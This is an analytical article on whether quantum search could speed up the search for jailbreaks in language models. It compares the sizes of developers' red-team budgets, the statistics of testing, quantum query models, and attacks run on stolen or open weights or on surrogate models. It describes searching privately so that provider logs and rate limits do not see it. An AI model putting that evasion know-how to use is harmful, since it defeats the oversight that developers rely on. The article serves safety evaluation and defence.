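|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 785 | 785 |
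| 100 | 10,000 | 78 | 7,800 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7 | 70,000 |

A single quantum machine needs over a thousand times fewer steps than a classical machine that tries the whole list. If 10,000 machines of either kind split the list, each classical machine makes 100 tries and each quantum machine runs seven rounds, so the quantum machines need only about 14 times fewer steps.

An attacker whose search would take too long on one quantum computer must use many, and halving the available time quadruples the number needed. Karagiannis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, uses Zalka's bound to calculate that a search for an AES-128 key would need about 140 million quantum computers if each could run at most 2⁶⁴ successive layers of the most resource-intensive type of gate. Karagiannis also examined new parallel search methods that other researchers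 had found with the help of AI. With one target, these methods take as many rounds as the best earlier ones. When any one of several targets will do, they reduce the number of rounds by a factor of at most 1.22, and Zalka's √K limit still applies.

### What the bound does not cover

The hybrid argument averages over every possible position of the failing input. Zalka notes that, for any particular position, someone could write an algorithm that does especially well there. The bound therefore protects a model only to the extent that the attacker cannot predict where its failures are.

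The argument also assumes that the attacker uses only the oracle's answers. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has a complete description of the function f and could try to analyse the calculation as well as run it. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues rules out fast black-box quantum algorithms for NP problems, but they state explicitly that it does not rule out all fast quantum algorithms for them. A fast algorithm would have to use the structure of the particular problem.

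Quantum computers can gain far more than a square root when a problem has the right structure. Shor's algorithm factorises large numbers by finding the period of a function whose values repeat at regular intervals, which takes exponentially fewer queries than any classical method would need. The function comes with a promise, a guarantee that it repeats in this way, which almost no randomly chosen function would. Aaronson describes a "hierarchy of structure" in which more structured functions are more likely to allow an exponential speedup, although only some kinds of structure do.

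For many years, researchers did not know how much structure a problem needs for an exponential quantum speedup. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) conjectured a statement about polynomials which implies that quantum algorithms have no exponential advantage on typical unstructured yes-or-no problems. Turturean (2026) proved the conjecture in November 2026 in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*. An unreleased Anthropic model found the proof, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain it for specialists in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*.

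The theorem concerns a quantum algorithm that makes T queries and then answers yes or no. A classical algorithm can estimate the probability of "yes" to within ε, for all but a fraction δ of possible oracles, using at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this bound is about 7 × 10³⁴, which is too large to help set a query budget. The bound matters because it is polynomial in T, which rules out exponential speedups on most oracles.

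A trained model, however, is not a typical oracle. "Most oracles" here means most of the possible ways to assign a verdict to every input, and nearly all of those are patternless. A language model's failures come from its training and may well follow patterns, which classical attackers could exploit too. The theorem also does not extend to every kind of search. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, who found an exponential quantum speedup for a search problem without structure. The square-root limit still holds for finding one flagged item in a list, which is a different problem from theirs.

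The remaining assumption in Zalka's proof is that quantum states evolve exactly linearly, as they do in standard quantum theory. Zalka says most physicists think this very likely. *Deriving Grover's lower bound from simple physical principles* (2016) shows that the limit would survive some changes to the theory. In hypothetical theories that satisfy five general principles and allow more complicated interference than quantum mechanics does, search still needs on the order of √(N/h) queries, where h is the highest order of interference the theory allows. For any fixed h, the number of queries therefore grows with the square root of the list's length.

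## What do red-team budgets assume about an attacker's queries?

The limits on quantum search give the minimum number of queries needed to find a failure that occurs with probability p, so a developer who wants to rely on them must first use tests to show that p is small. The test budgets that developers published in 2025 and 2026 range from a few hundred prompts to 200,000 hours of computing time. Few of them lead to an upper limit on p, and all count classical queries.

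### How developers size their tests

The simplest budget is a fixed set of prompts. Testers send each one to the model and count the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's account of the model's safety tests, reports several such counts. Astra refused 98.2% of a set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.8% to 99.5%. That width corresponds to a few hundred independent prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used a longer list of 7,826 harmful requests, which produced 46,956 attempts with fixed prompts against each of two Anthropic models and 15,652 matched attempts against each of three.

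Other tests measure how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, maintains a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 of these attacks. The estimated chance of success was 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in 15. OpenAI reports 8.5% in 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, using 1,810 attacks from the same series.

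Some budgets allow more attempts and let the attacking program learn from the answers. Anthropic gave one of Gray Swan's automated attackers 200 attempts at each test scenario and limited one of its own to 400 calls to the model. OpenAI measures how often Astra withstands all n attempts, for increasing values of n.

Developers often report human testing in hours. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, or roughly 88 an hour. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. Neither obtained a working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone.

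The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to succeed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Even so, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a more recent test in which the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. At Trajectory Labs' pace, a red team would send only about 600 requests in seven hours, although an automated attack can send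 many more.

OpenAI also reports that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on A100-class processors, counting only time spent running the model under test. The testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the rules of its safeguards, which outsiders cannot do.

A bug bounty sets a prize and a deadline instead of a query budget. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, which offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five forbidden biology questions. Testing was open for three months, and the published terms did not specify a query limit.

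These counts use different units. A request may be one step in a long attack, while an attempt may include a whole conversation. In the search problem, one query is a complete attempt, including the judge's verdict, so Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests amount to fewer than 6,500 queries.

### Which budgets include a model of the attacker

A success rate for a given number of attempts assumes an attacker who draws that many attacks from the tested pool and needs only one to work. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 runs succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 1.05% of the time, close to the reported 1.0%.

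This simple model can fail badly at higher rates. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, almost every attack would have succeeded by then, but more than a fifth had not. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, so the average rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the outcome of a long attack on a particular target.

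The confidence intervals on fixed prompt sets show how much the refusal rate might change if OpenAI drew another sample of similar prompts, but not how many prompts an attacker will try.

Budgets set as expert hours, processor hours, bug bounties or limits such as 400 calls involve no statistical model. They show whether a given amount of effort was enough to find a failure. This can be better evidence than random sampling, because experts look where they expect to find failures. But no formula converts 74 unsuccessful hours into a value of p, or into the chance that an attacker succeeds in the 75th hour.

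Developers set such limits by judging how many attempts a real attacker could make. Anthropic says its tests are deliberately generous to the attacker in allowing 200 attempts per scenario, since outsiders usually do not know the exact system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. OpenAI expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind and aims to make finding them slow and difficult. It can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

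This reasoning assumes that risk is roughly proportional to the number of queries, which is about right for a classical attacker who samples at random. But if the attacker can make coherent queries, the chance of success, while it is small, grows with the square of the number of queries, so a query limit gives much less protection.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw N independent inputs from a distribution D and none of them fails. If the failure probability is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this probability to 5%:

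(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a test of 300 random inputs that finds no failures supports a failure probability below 1%. "95% confidence" means that if p were above 3/N, a test of N inputs would find no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 3/N, because that chance would also depend on the testers' prior beliefs.

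Higher confidence requires relatively few additional queries. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. The number also rises if the test finds failures. At 95% confidence, it is 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. In a test of Fable 5.1 operating a computer, Anthropic recorded two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. The observed rate is 0.07%, but if the attempts were independent, true rates up to about 0.22% would remain plausible.

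The upper limit on an attack's success rate depends on whether the attempts are independent. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. With its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.27%. But ten attempts at the same scenario may all fail for the same reason. The test would then contain only 110 independent trials, and the limit would be 2.7%.

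Anthropic's results without those safeguards suggest that the attempts were far from independent. The attacks succeeded 29 times, but in only ten of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. The true limit with safeguards is therefore probably closer to 2.7% than to 0.27%. That limit also applies only to similar attacks, which the testers originally developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

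The rule of three also does not apply directly to expert red-teaming. None of 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts produced anything an attacker could use. If the prompts had been independent random draws, that result would have supported p below about one in 2,200. But people wrote some of them, presumably choosing ones that seemed promising, so the prompts are not a random sample from any distribution an attacker could be expected to use.

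### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts

Specialised estimators, such as those Wu and Hilton tested, can sometimes estimate the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead used elicitation probabilities to predict failures that a small test had missed.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance, between 0 and 1, that it produces a harmful answer on a given try. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when testers try them once, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Elicitation probabilities therefore reflect differences between prompts that a count of failures does not.

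Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling would take an enormous number of answers. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each successive token. This takes a single pass through the model, however small the probability, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful information.

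The forecast then has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and, for each, find the fraction S of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of n prompts, and reversing the formula in step 1 turns it back into a probability.

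The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

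Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is. The method of Jones and colleagues gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared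 with 72% for the simpler method. Accuracy improved with larger test samples, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

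They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work. It is the chance that matters to an attacker who samples prompts and seeds at random, and it is roughly np for small p. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts, for up to 500,000 queries, had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

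All of this assumes that attackers are non-adaptive, meaning they do not change their prompts in response to the model's answers, and that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, the forecast can change considerably from one test sample to another.

### How many clean tests are enough?

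A developer might want to guarantee that an attacker who makes q queries has at most a small chance δ of finding a failing input. The following calculation combines the rule of three with the success formulas for classical and quantum search. It assumes that tester and attacker draw inputs from the same distribution, that the tests are independent, and that the attacker learns about the model only through the judge's verdicts.

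A classical attacker who makes q random tries succeeds with probability at most qp. Keeping this below δ requires p to be at most δ/q. Since N clean tests support p below 3/N, the tester needs 3/N to be no larger than δ/q, or

N ≥ 3q/δ.

An attacker with q coherent queries succeeds with probability at most (2q + 1)²p, which is about 4q²p when q is large. Keeping this below δ requires p to be at most δ/(4q²), so the tester needs about

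N ≥ 12q²/δ.

For q = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the tester must show that the failure probability p is below one in 100,000 for the classical attacker, which requires 300,000 clean tests, and below one in 400 million for the quantum attacker, which requires 1.2 billion. The quantum test is larger by a factor of 4q, here 4,000, regardless of δ.

The table applies the formulas to some numbers from current budgets, with δ at 1%. It counts each attempt or request as one complete query.

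| Attacker's queries | Comparable budget | Clean tests needed, classical attacker | Clean tests needed, coherent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark | 4,500 | 270,000 |
| 200 | Attempts per scenario by Gray Swan's automated attacker | 60,000 | 48 million |
| 1,000 | None (round number) | 300,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 6,500 | Requests by Trajectory Labs | 1.95 million | 51 billion |

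The same formulas can be used to calculate how many attacker queries a given test covers. A test of a million random inputs with no failures limits a classical attacker to a 1% chance of success for about 3,300 queries, but a quantum attacker for only about 28. Franco's 46,956 fixed-prompt attempts per model are less than a sixth of the 300,000 tests that the classical formula requires for 1,000 queries. Even a random test of 46,956 inputs with no failures would hold a classical attacker to 1% for only about 156 queries, and a quantum attacker for about six. Budgets of this size therefore cannot rule out rare failures that a classical attacker could find by making many queries.

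VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injections in a restricted coding environment. Even if we treat those attempts as independent random draws, 200 is too small a test to rule out a p as high as 1.5%. At that rate, 15 classical tries would succeed about 20% of the time, while six rounds of Grover's algorithm would find a failing input almost every time.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would also need to extend much further to cover a quantum attacker. When success is unlikely, q coherent queries are about as effective as 4q² classical draws, so the 90,000 prompts in their longest forecasts of the worst prompt correspond to only 150 coherent queries. Covering 1,000 coherent queries would mean forecasting to about four million prompts, well beyond the range they checked.

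Testing on this scale is possible but expensive when answers are short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 200-token prompt with a 300-token answer would cost about 1.4 cents, so 300,000 tests would cost about $4,000 and 1.2 billion about $16 million, excluding the judge. Tests in which the model carries out a long task would cost far more. A developer who found a failure and retrained the model would have to restart the count, because the new model would have a different p. A tester with a quantum computer could reduce the number of runs.

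The right value of q also differs between the two kinds of attacker. Classical tries add up across people. If 1,000 attackers make 1,000 random tries each, the developer faces a million tries and needs 300 million clean tests to keep the total risk at 1%. Separate quantum searches do not combine into one long search, which could raise the chance of success about a million times. If 1,000 quantum attackers make 1,000 coherent queries each, their total chance of success is at most about 1,000 times that of one attacker. The developer then needs 1.2 trillion clean tests, still 4,000 times the classical number.

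### When the attacker uses different prompts

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the tester and attacker draw prompts from the same distribution. If the attacker's prompts cause failures c times as often as the tester's, the tester needs c times as many tests under both formulas. With c = 100, the number of tests needed for an attacker making 1,000 queries rises from 300,000 to 30 million if the attacker is classical, and from 1.2 billion to 120 billion if the attacker is quantum.

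Better prompts can therefore be as valuable to an attacker as a quantum computer. A classical attacker with 1,000 queries would gain as much from finding prompts that made the model fail 4,000 times as often as from switching to coherent queries with the old prompts. Better prompts help less if the attacker already has coherent queries, because a hundredfold increase in p reduces the number of classical tries a hundredfold but the number of coherent queries only tenfold.

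Anthropic's tests show that changing the attacker can raise the success rate about sixfold against the same system. Gray Swan trained two versions of its automated attacker for coding tasks, the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. Without the additional safeguards against prompt injection, 9.26% of the earlier version's attempts succeeded, compared with 56.87% of the later version's. In both tests, every successful attack was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that handles requests that a safety filter diverts from Fable 5.1.

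Testers can limit this problem if they know which sources of prompts an attacker might use. If a tenth of the random test prompts come from the attacker's source, the model's failure probability on the attacker's prompts can be at most ten times the tester's average, so c is at most 10. If the test includes nothing from that source, a clean result places no limit on c. An adaptive attacker's chance of success can also change with every query, so no single value of p describes it.

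## Can an attacker put quantum queries to a real model?

The test sizes calculated for a quantum attacker assume coherent queries. Companies that sell access to a model do not offer these, because their customers send text and get text back. An attacker who wants coherent queries must run the model on a quantum computer, which normally requires a copy of its weights.

### What happens to a superposition on its way to a hosted model

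A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Suppose an attacker's quantum computer holds a superposition of a million prompts. The interface accepts only a string of characters, so the attacker has to measure the superposition before sending anything, which leaves a single prompt. *NISQ Security and Complexity via Simple Classical Reasoning* (2025) defines a classical query in the same way, as one where the algorithm measures its input register and then passes the result to the oracle.

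*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Search Algorithms* (Rosmanis, 2022) gives a small example in which a register holds inputs 3, 5 and 6 in superposition, and only input 3 is a target. A classical query leaves the attacker with one of the three inputs, picked at random, and its verdict. The attacker could have done just as well by picking a prompt at random and typing it in.

Sending the superposition as light through an optical fibre would not help, because the receiving equipment turns the signal into definite bits. The provider's software then copies those bits for filtering and logging. Each copy records which prompt arrived, which prevents the interference that Grover's algorithm needs. Even if the provider kept no logs, the processors would prevent it too, because an ordinary chip represents each bit by an electric charge that constantly interacts with its surroundings, and it overwrites intermediate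 results instead of uncomputing them.

The model's answers are classical too. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues note in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) that most interfaces give at best log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose particular tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide even those. A log-probability can give an attacker more information than a refusal, but it still describes only one prompt.

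### Q1 and Q2 attackers

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of quantum attacker. *Quantum Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* (Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues, 2015) calls them Q1 and Q2. A Q1 attacker has a quantum computer but can query the target only classically. A Q2 attacker can also send the target a superposition of inputs and receive the corresponding superposition of outputs. *Unclonability and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Doosti, 2022) calls the same two attackers "offline" and "online".

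A Grover search for an AES key needs only a Q1 attacker, who obtains a few messages and their encrypted versions by ordinary means. The attacker's own quantum computer then runs AES on a superposition of all possible keys and searches for the one that turns those messages into their encrypted versions. This works because the design of AES is public and only the key is secret.

A search for jailbreaks in a hosted model cannot follow the same plan, because the weights are secret and the attacker has no copy of the model to run. Searching for the weights as if they were a key would be infeasible. Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights, so even if each were a single bit, Grover's algorithm would need about 2 to the power of four billion rounds.

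In the attacks that Kaplan and colleagues studied, a Q1 attacker needs as much data from the target as a classical attacker does. One attack looks for a slight statistical bias in a cipher's output. If the bias is one in a thousand, classical and Q1 attackers both need about a million samples, while a Q2 attacker needs about a thousand queries.

*Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, which the US standards agency NIST wrote for designers of quantum-resistant cryptography, assumes an attacker can make up to 2⁶⁴ chosen queries. NIST is "primarily concerned" with classical queries rather than quantum ones.

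### Why classical queries bring no Grover gain

A Q1 attacker can use a quantum computer to choose each prompt based on earlier answers. A classical computer could simulate that calculation, though it might take impossibly long, and then send the same prompts with the same probabilities and get the same answers. A quantum computer can therefore save time between classical queries, but it cannot reduce the number of queries below what a classical attacker with unlimited time would need.

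An attacker who knows only the model's verdicts has little to calculate between queries. Each refusal rules out one prompt and gives no information about the others, so the attacker has to try prompts one by one.

Rosmanis asked whether an attacker with a few coherent queries could make up the rest with classical ones. For c classical and q coherent queries on a list of N inputs with one hit, the chance of success is at most

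(2√c + 2q + 1)²/N.

In a list of a million items, a search with 1,000 classical queries and 100 coherent ones succeeds at most 7% of the time. The 100 coherent queries alone give a 4% chance. Rosmanis concluded that a successful search of N items needs either on the order of √N coherent queries or on the order of N classical ones.

The superposition must also survive from one query to the next. If the attacker has to measure and discard all the qubits after every q coherent queries, searching a list of N items takes on the order of √N + N/q queries (Ambainis, Gilyén and Kokainis, 2026, *Tight bounds for hybrid quantum-classical query algorithms*). For a list of a million, that is roughly 10,000 queries when q is 100 and roughly a million when q is 1, so an attacker who could make only isolated coherent queries would gain at most a constant factor.

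### Could someone trick a provider into answering quantum queries?

In 2015, Kaplan and colleagues doubted that system designers could keep access classical once quantum technology became common. A device meant to give classical answers might contain parts, such as optical fibres, that a quantum attacker could exploit. In *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016), Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues considered a defence that measures every query as it arrives, but warned that it would take meticulous engineering with an uncertain outcome. They cited as a precedent attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing secret keys that is secure in theory but has had flaws in its equipment.

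Gagliardoni, Hülsing and Schaffner (2015), in *Semantic Security and Indistinguishability in the Quantum World*, describe such an attack as a thought experiment. An attacker seals a tiny encryption chip in an isolation chamber, cools it to a very low temperature and shields it from outside interference. If the chip then began to show quantum behaviour, the attacker could use a laser and beam splitters to feed it a superposition of messages. Gagliardoni and colleagues say it is unclear what a future attacker could achieve, and assume the worst case, as cryptographers usually do.

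A hosted model runs on processors in a data centre, which a customer cannot cool or shield. For a quantum query to work, the model's entire calculation would also have to stay coherent. Providers have reasons to read every prompt, such as billing and filtering, and reading a prompt sent in superposition destroys the superposition. Bonnetain, Schrottenloher and Sibleyras (2021), in *Beyond quadratic speedups in quantum attacks on symmetric schemes*, judge that designers could block quantum queries without much difficulty. Kaplan and colleagues conceded in 2015 that the Q2 model, in which attackers can make quantum queries, might be unrealistic. They valued it partly because a cipher that withstands Q2 attackers is secure in every other setting.

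The concern would be more serious if providers ran their models on quantum computers and customers could reach them through a quantum network. Doosti mentions that quantum computers may one day run even classical algorithms. A provider could still measure each prompt and record it in a classical log before running the model, though Doosti points out that attackers might then target the measuring equipment.

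### Structured problems that need only classical queries

Real attackers have limited time, so a quantum computer can help them even when every query is classical. The Even–Mansour cipher is a simple example. It encrypts an n-bit message x as

P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂,

where P is a public scrambling function and k₁ and k₂ are secret keys. If we combine the encrypted message with P(x) using ⊕, the result is the same for x as for x ⊕ k₁. The key k₁ is therefore a hidden period. Simon's algorithm, a quantum method for finding such periods, recovers it with about n coherent queries.

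Bonnetain, Hosoyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries*, found a way to do this with classical queries, known as the offline Simon attack:

1. The attacker makes classical queries to encrypt all 2^(n/3) messages whose last two-thirds of bits are zero.
2. The attacker's quantum computer stores the answers as a superposition.
3. Grover's algorithm searches for the last two-thirds of k₁. To test each guess, the computer combines the stored answers with its own calculation of P and uses Simon's method to check for a period, which normally appears only if the guess is right.
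4. After each test, uncomputing restores the stored answers so that the next round can use them again.

There are 2^(2n/3) possible guesses, so the search takes about 2^(n/3) rounds. For n = 96, the attack needs about four billion classical queries and four billion rounds. A classical attack with the same number of queries takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, four billion times the number of quantum rounds, although each quantum round involves many operations.

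Other constructions are even more vulnerable. In 2021, Bonnetain and colleagues described one for which the best classical attack takes about T^2.5 steps and a quantum attack with classical queries takes about T, ignoring smaller factors. *Post Quantum Insecurity from LWE* (2022) presents contrived encryption and signature schemes that resist classical attackers but that a quantum attacker can break with a few classical queries.

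The offline Simon attack requires an exact algebraic pattern, called a hidden period, and a public component that the attacker can run in superposition. Nobody has identified a similar pattern in a language model's refusals. But an open model that resembles the target may give an attacker a rough equivalent of the public component.

### Attackers who hold the weights

An attacker with a copy of the weights can make coherent queries without the provider's help. When Bonnetain and colleagues discussed blocking quantum queries in 2021, they noted an exception for anyone who has a cipher's complete specification and can therefore build the quantum oracle from it. Gagliardoni and colleagues made the same point about anyone who receives a program's code.

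Turning a model into a quantum circuit is straightforward in principle. The model's arithmetic reduces to logical operations on bits, which Toffoli gates can carry out reversibly with extra memory or time. The weights are known constants in the circuit, and only the prompt and the random seed need to be in superposition. The attacker adds a judge and, after each query, uncomputes everything except the verdict. The resulting circuit would be enormous, which may still make the search impractical.

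Experimenters who test quantum attacks in the laboratory also need to know the target. *Quantum Cryptanalysis on IBM Quantum Hardware* (2026) reports period-finding on small versions of the Even–Mansour cipher. Such a test requires the experimenters to build the cipher into the circuit themselves.

Attackers can download the weights of models whose developers publish them, such as the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They might steal the weights of a closed model. If they can't get the target's weights, they can use a surrogate, a model that behaves similarly, and hope that it shares the target's failures.

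The following comparison assumes blind sampling and one failing input per million draws. The quantum figure also assumes that the attacker knows this rate.

| Attacker's resources | Search for one failing input | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model and an ordinary computer | About a million classical queries | Every query |
| Hosted model and a quantum computer | About a million classical queries | Every query |
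| Copy of the weights and an ordinary computer | About a million private classical queries | Only later use of the prompt |
| Copy of the weights and a quantum computer | About 785 private coherent queries | Only later use of the prompt |

An attacker who has the weights can run the search on a private copy, where the developer can't see it, with or without a quantum computer. Rate limits, account bans and logs don't apply to that copy, so the attacker's computing budget determines the number of queries. Once the weights are public or stolen, a developer can no longer assume, for example, that attackers get only 1,000 attempts before detection. The attacker can also examine or alter the weights, which allows classical methods that may be much faster than blind search.

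The 4q-fold increase in test size calculated for coherent queries does not apply to a hosted model whose weights are secure. The developer still has to consider surrogate models, which can reduce the number of queries even a classical attacker needs to make to the hosted model.

### Does a failure found on a copy work on the deployed system?

An attacker who only wants the forbidden output can get it from the private copy. To attack someone else's service, or get help from a hosted model more capable than the copy, the attacker needs a prompt that also works there.

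Even an exact copy of the weights may behave differently from the deployed system. A search over prompts and seeds finds a prompt that makes the model fail with a particular seed, but a user of a hosted model normally controls only the prompt. A prompt that works with nearly every seed should also work online, but one that works with one seed in a million would take about a million online attempts. To be useful, the search has to find prompts with a high elicitation probability.

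The provider may also add its own instructions, train the model further after someone has copied it, or check prompts and answers with filters that the attacker does not have. Such safeguards can make a large difference, as they did in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker can build a guess at the filters into the judge, but can check that guess only through online attempts.

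A surrogate is also a different model from the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how well jailbreaks transfer between models, using 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open models. They describe transfer as highly inconsistent, especially when the target has had extensive safety training. Transfer was more likely when a jailbreak worked strongly on the first model and when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. Among 380 model pairs, they found none with high similarity and poor transfer. Training a surrogate to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions also improved transfer, so refusing harmful requests does not prevent an attacker from building a better surrogate.

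Closed models are also vulnerable to this. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that attackers can search for failures on an open model and then use them against a closed one with a fraction of the original compute.

Chlenski and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about surrogates. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, and removed sentences one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. The median agreement score between open and closed models was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two models can give similar answers for different reasons. These were ordinary questions, but a rare failure may depend on exactly how a model responds to small details of a prompt. Angell and colleagues used established jailbreak strategies, which may transfer better than a one-in-a-million failure found by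 blind search.

Suppose one input in a million makes the surrogate fail, and each such input independently has a 10% chance of working on the hosted model (the transfer rate). The attacker then needs ten of these inputs on average. Finding them takes about 7,850 private coherent queries on a quantum computer, or about ten million private tries on an ordinary one. Either way, the attacker sends only about ten prompts to the hosted model.

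If only one in 10,000 surrogate failures transfers to the hosted model, both attackers need about 10,000 online attempts, and the quantum attacker also needs about 7.9 million private coherent queries. The surrogate stops being useful when its failures work on that model no more often than random prompts do.

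## Does the speedup survive random outputs and mistaken judges?

An attacker with a copy of the weights could in principle make coherent queries, but the query counts so far assume every query gives the right verdict. In practice, language models' answers are partly random, quantum hardware makes errors, and judges sometimes flag harmless answers. Some kinds of error remove the square-root speedup entirely, while others only increase the resources the attacker needs.

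### Queries that silently do nothing

Regev and Schiff (2012), in *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle*, considered an oracle that sometimes skips a query without giving any sign of it. With probability 1 − ε, a query flips the sign of the failing input's amplitude as usual. With probability ε, it does nothing. Regev and Schiff proved that any quantum algorithm that can tell, with at least 90% reliability, whether a list of N inputs contains a failing one needs more than

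εN/(10(1 − ε)) queries.

For any fixed ε, this number grows in proportion to N, as it does in classical search. If the oracle skips one query in ten, searching a list of a million inputs takes more than 11,000 queries, and searching a list of a trillion takes more than 11 billion. With a perfect oracle, Grover's algorithm needs 785 queries for the first list and 785,000 for the second.

A skipped query reverses the algorithm's progress. Each round consists of two reflections of the arrow, and the query performs the first. In a search for one failing input among a million, 400 rounds turn the arrow to about 46 degrees above the horizontal. If the oracle skips the next query, only the second reflection happens, and the arrow ends up about 46 degrees below the horizontal. The next 400 rounds only bring it back to the horizontal, where the chance of a hit is almost zero. With many skipped queries,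 the arrow moves back and forth in a random walk. It has to get about √N steps from its start to reach the failing input, which takes a random walk about N steps, so Grover's algorithm becomes no better than trying the inputs one by one.

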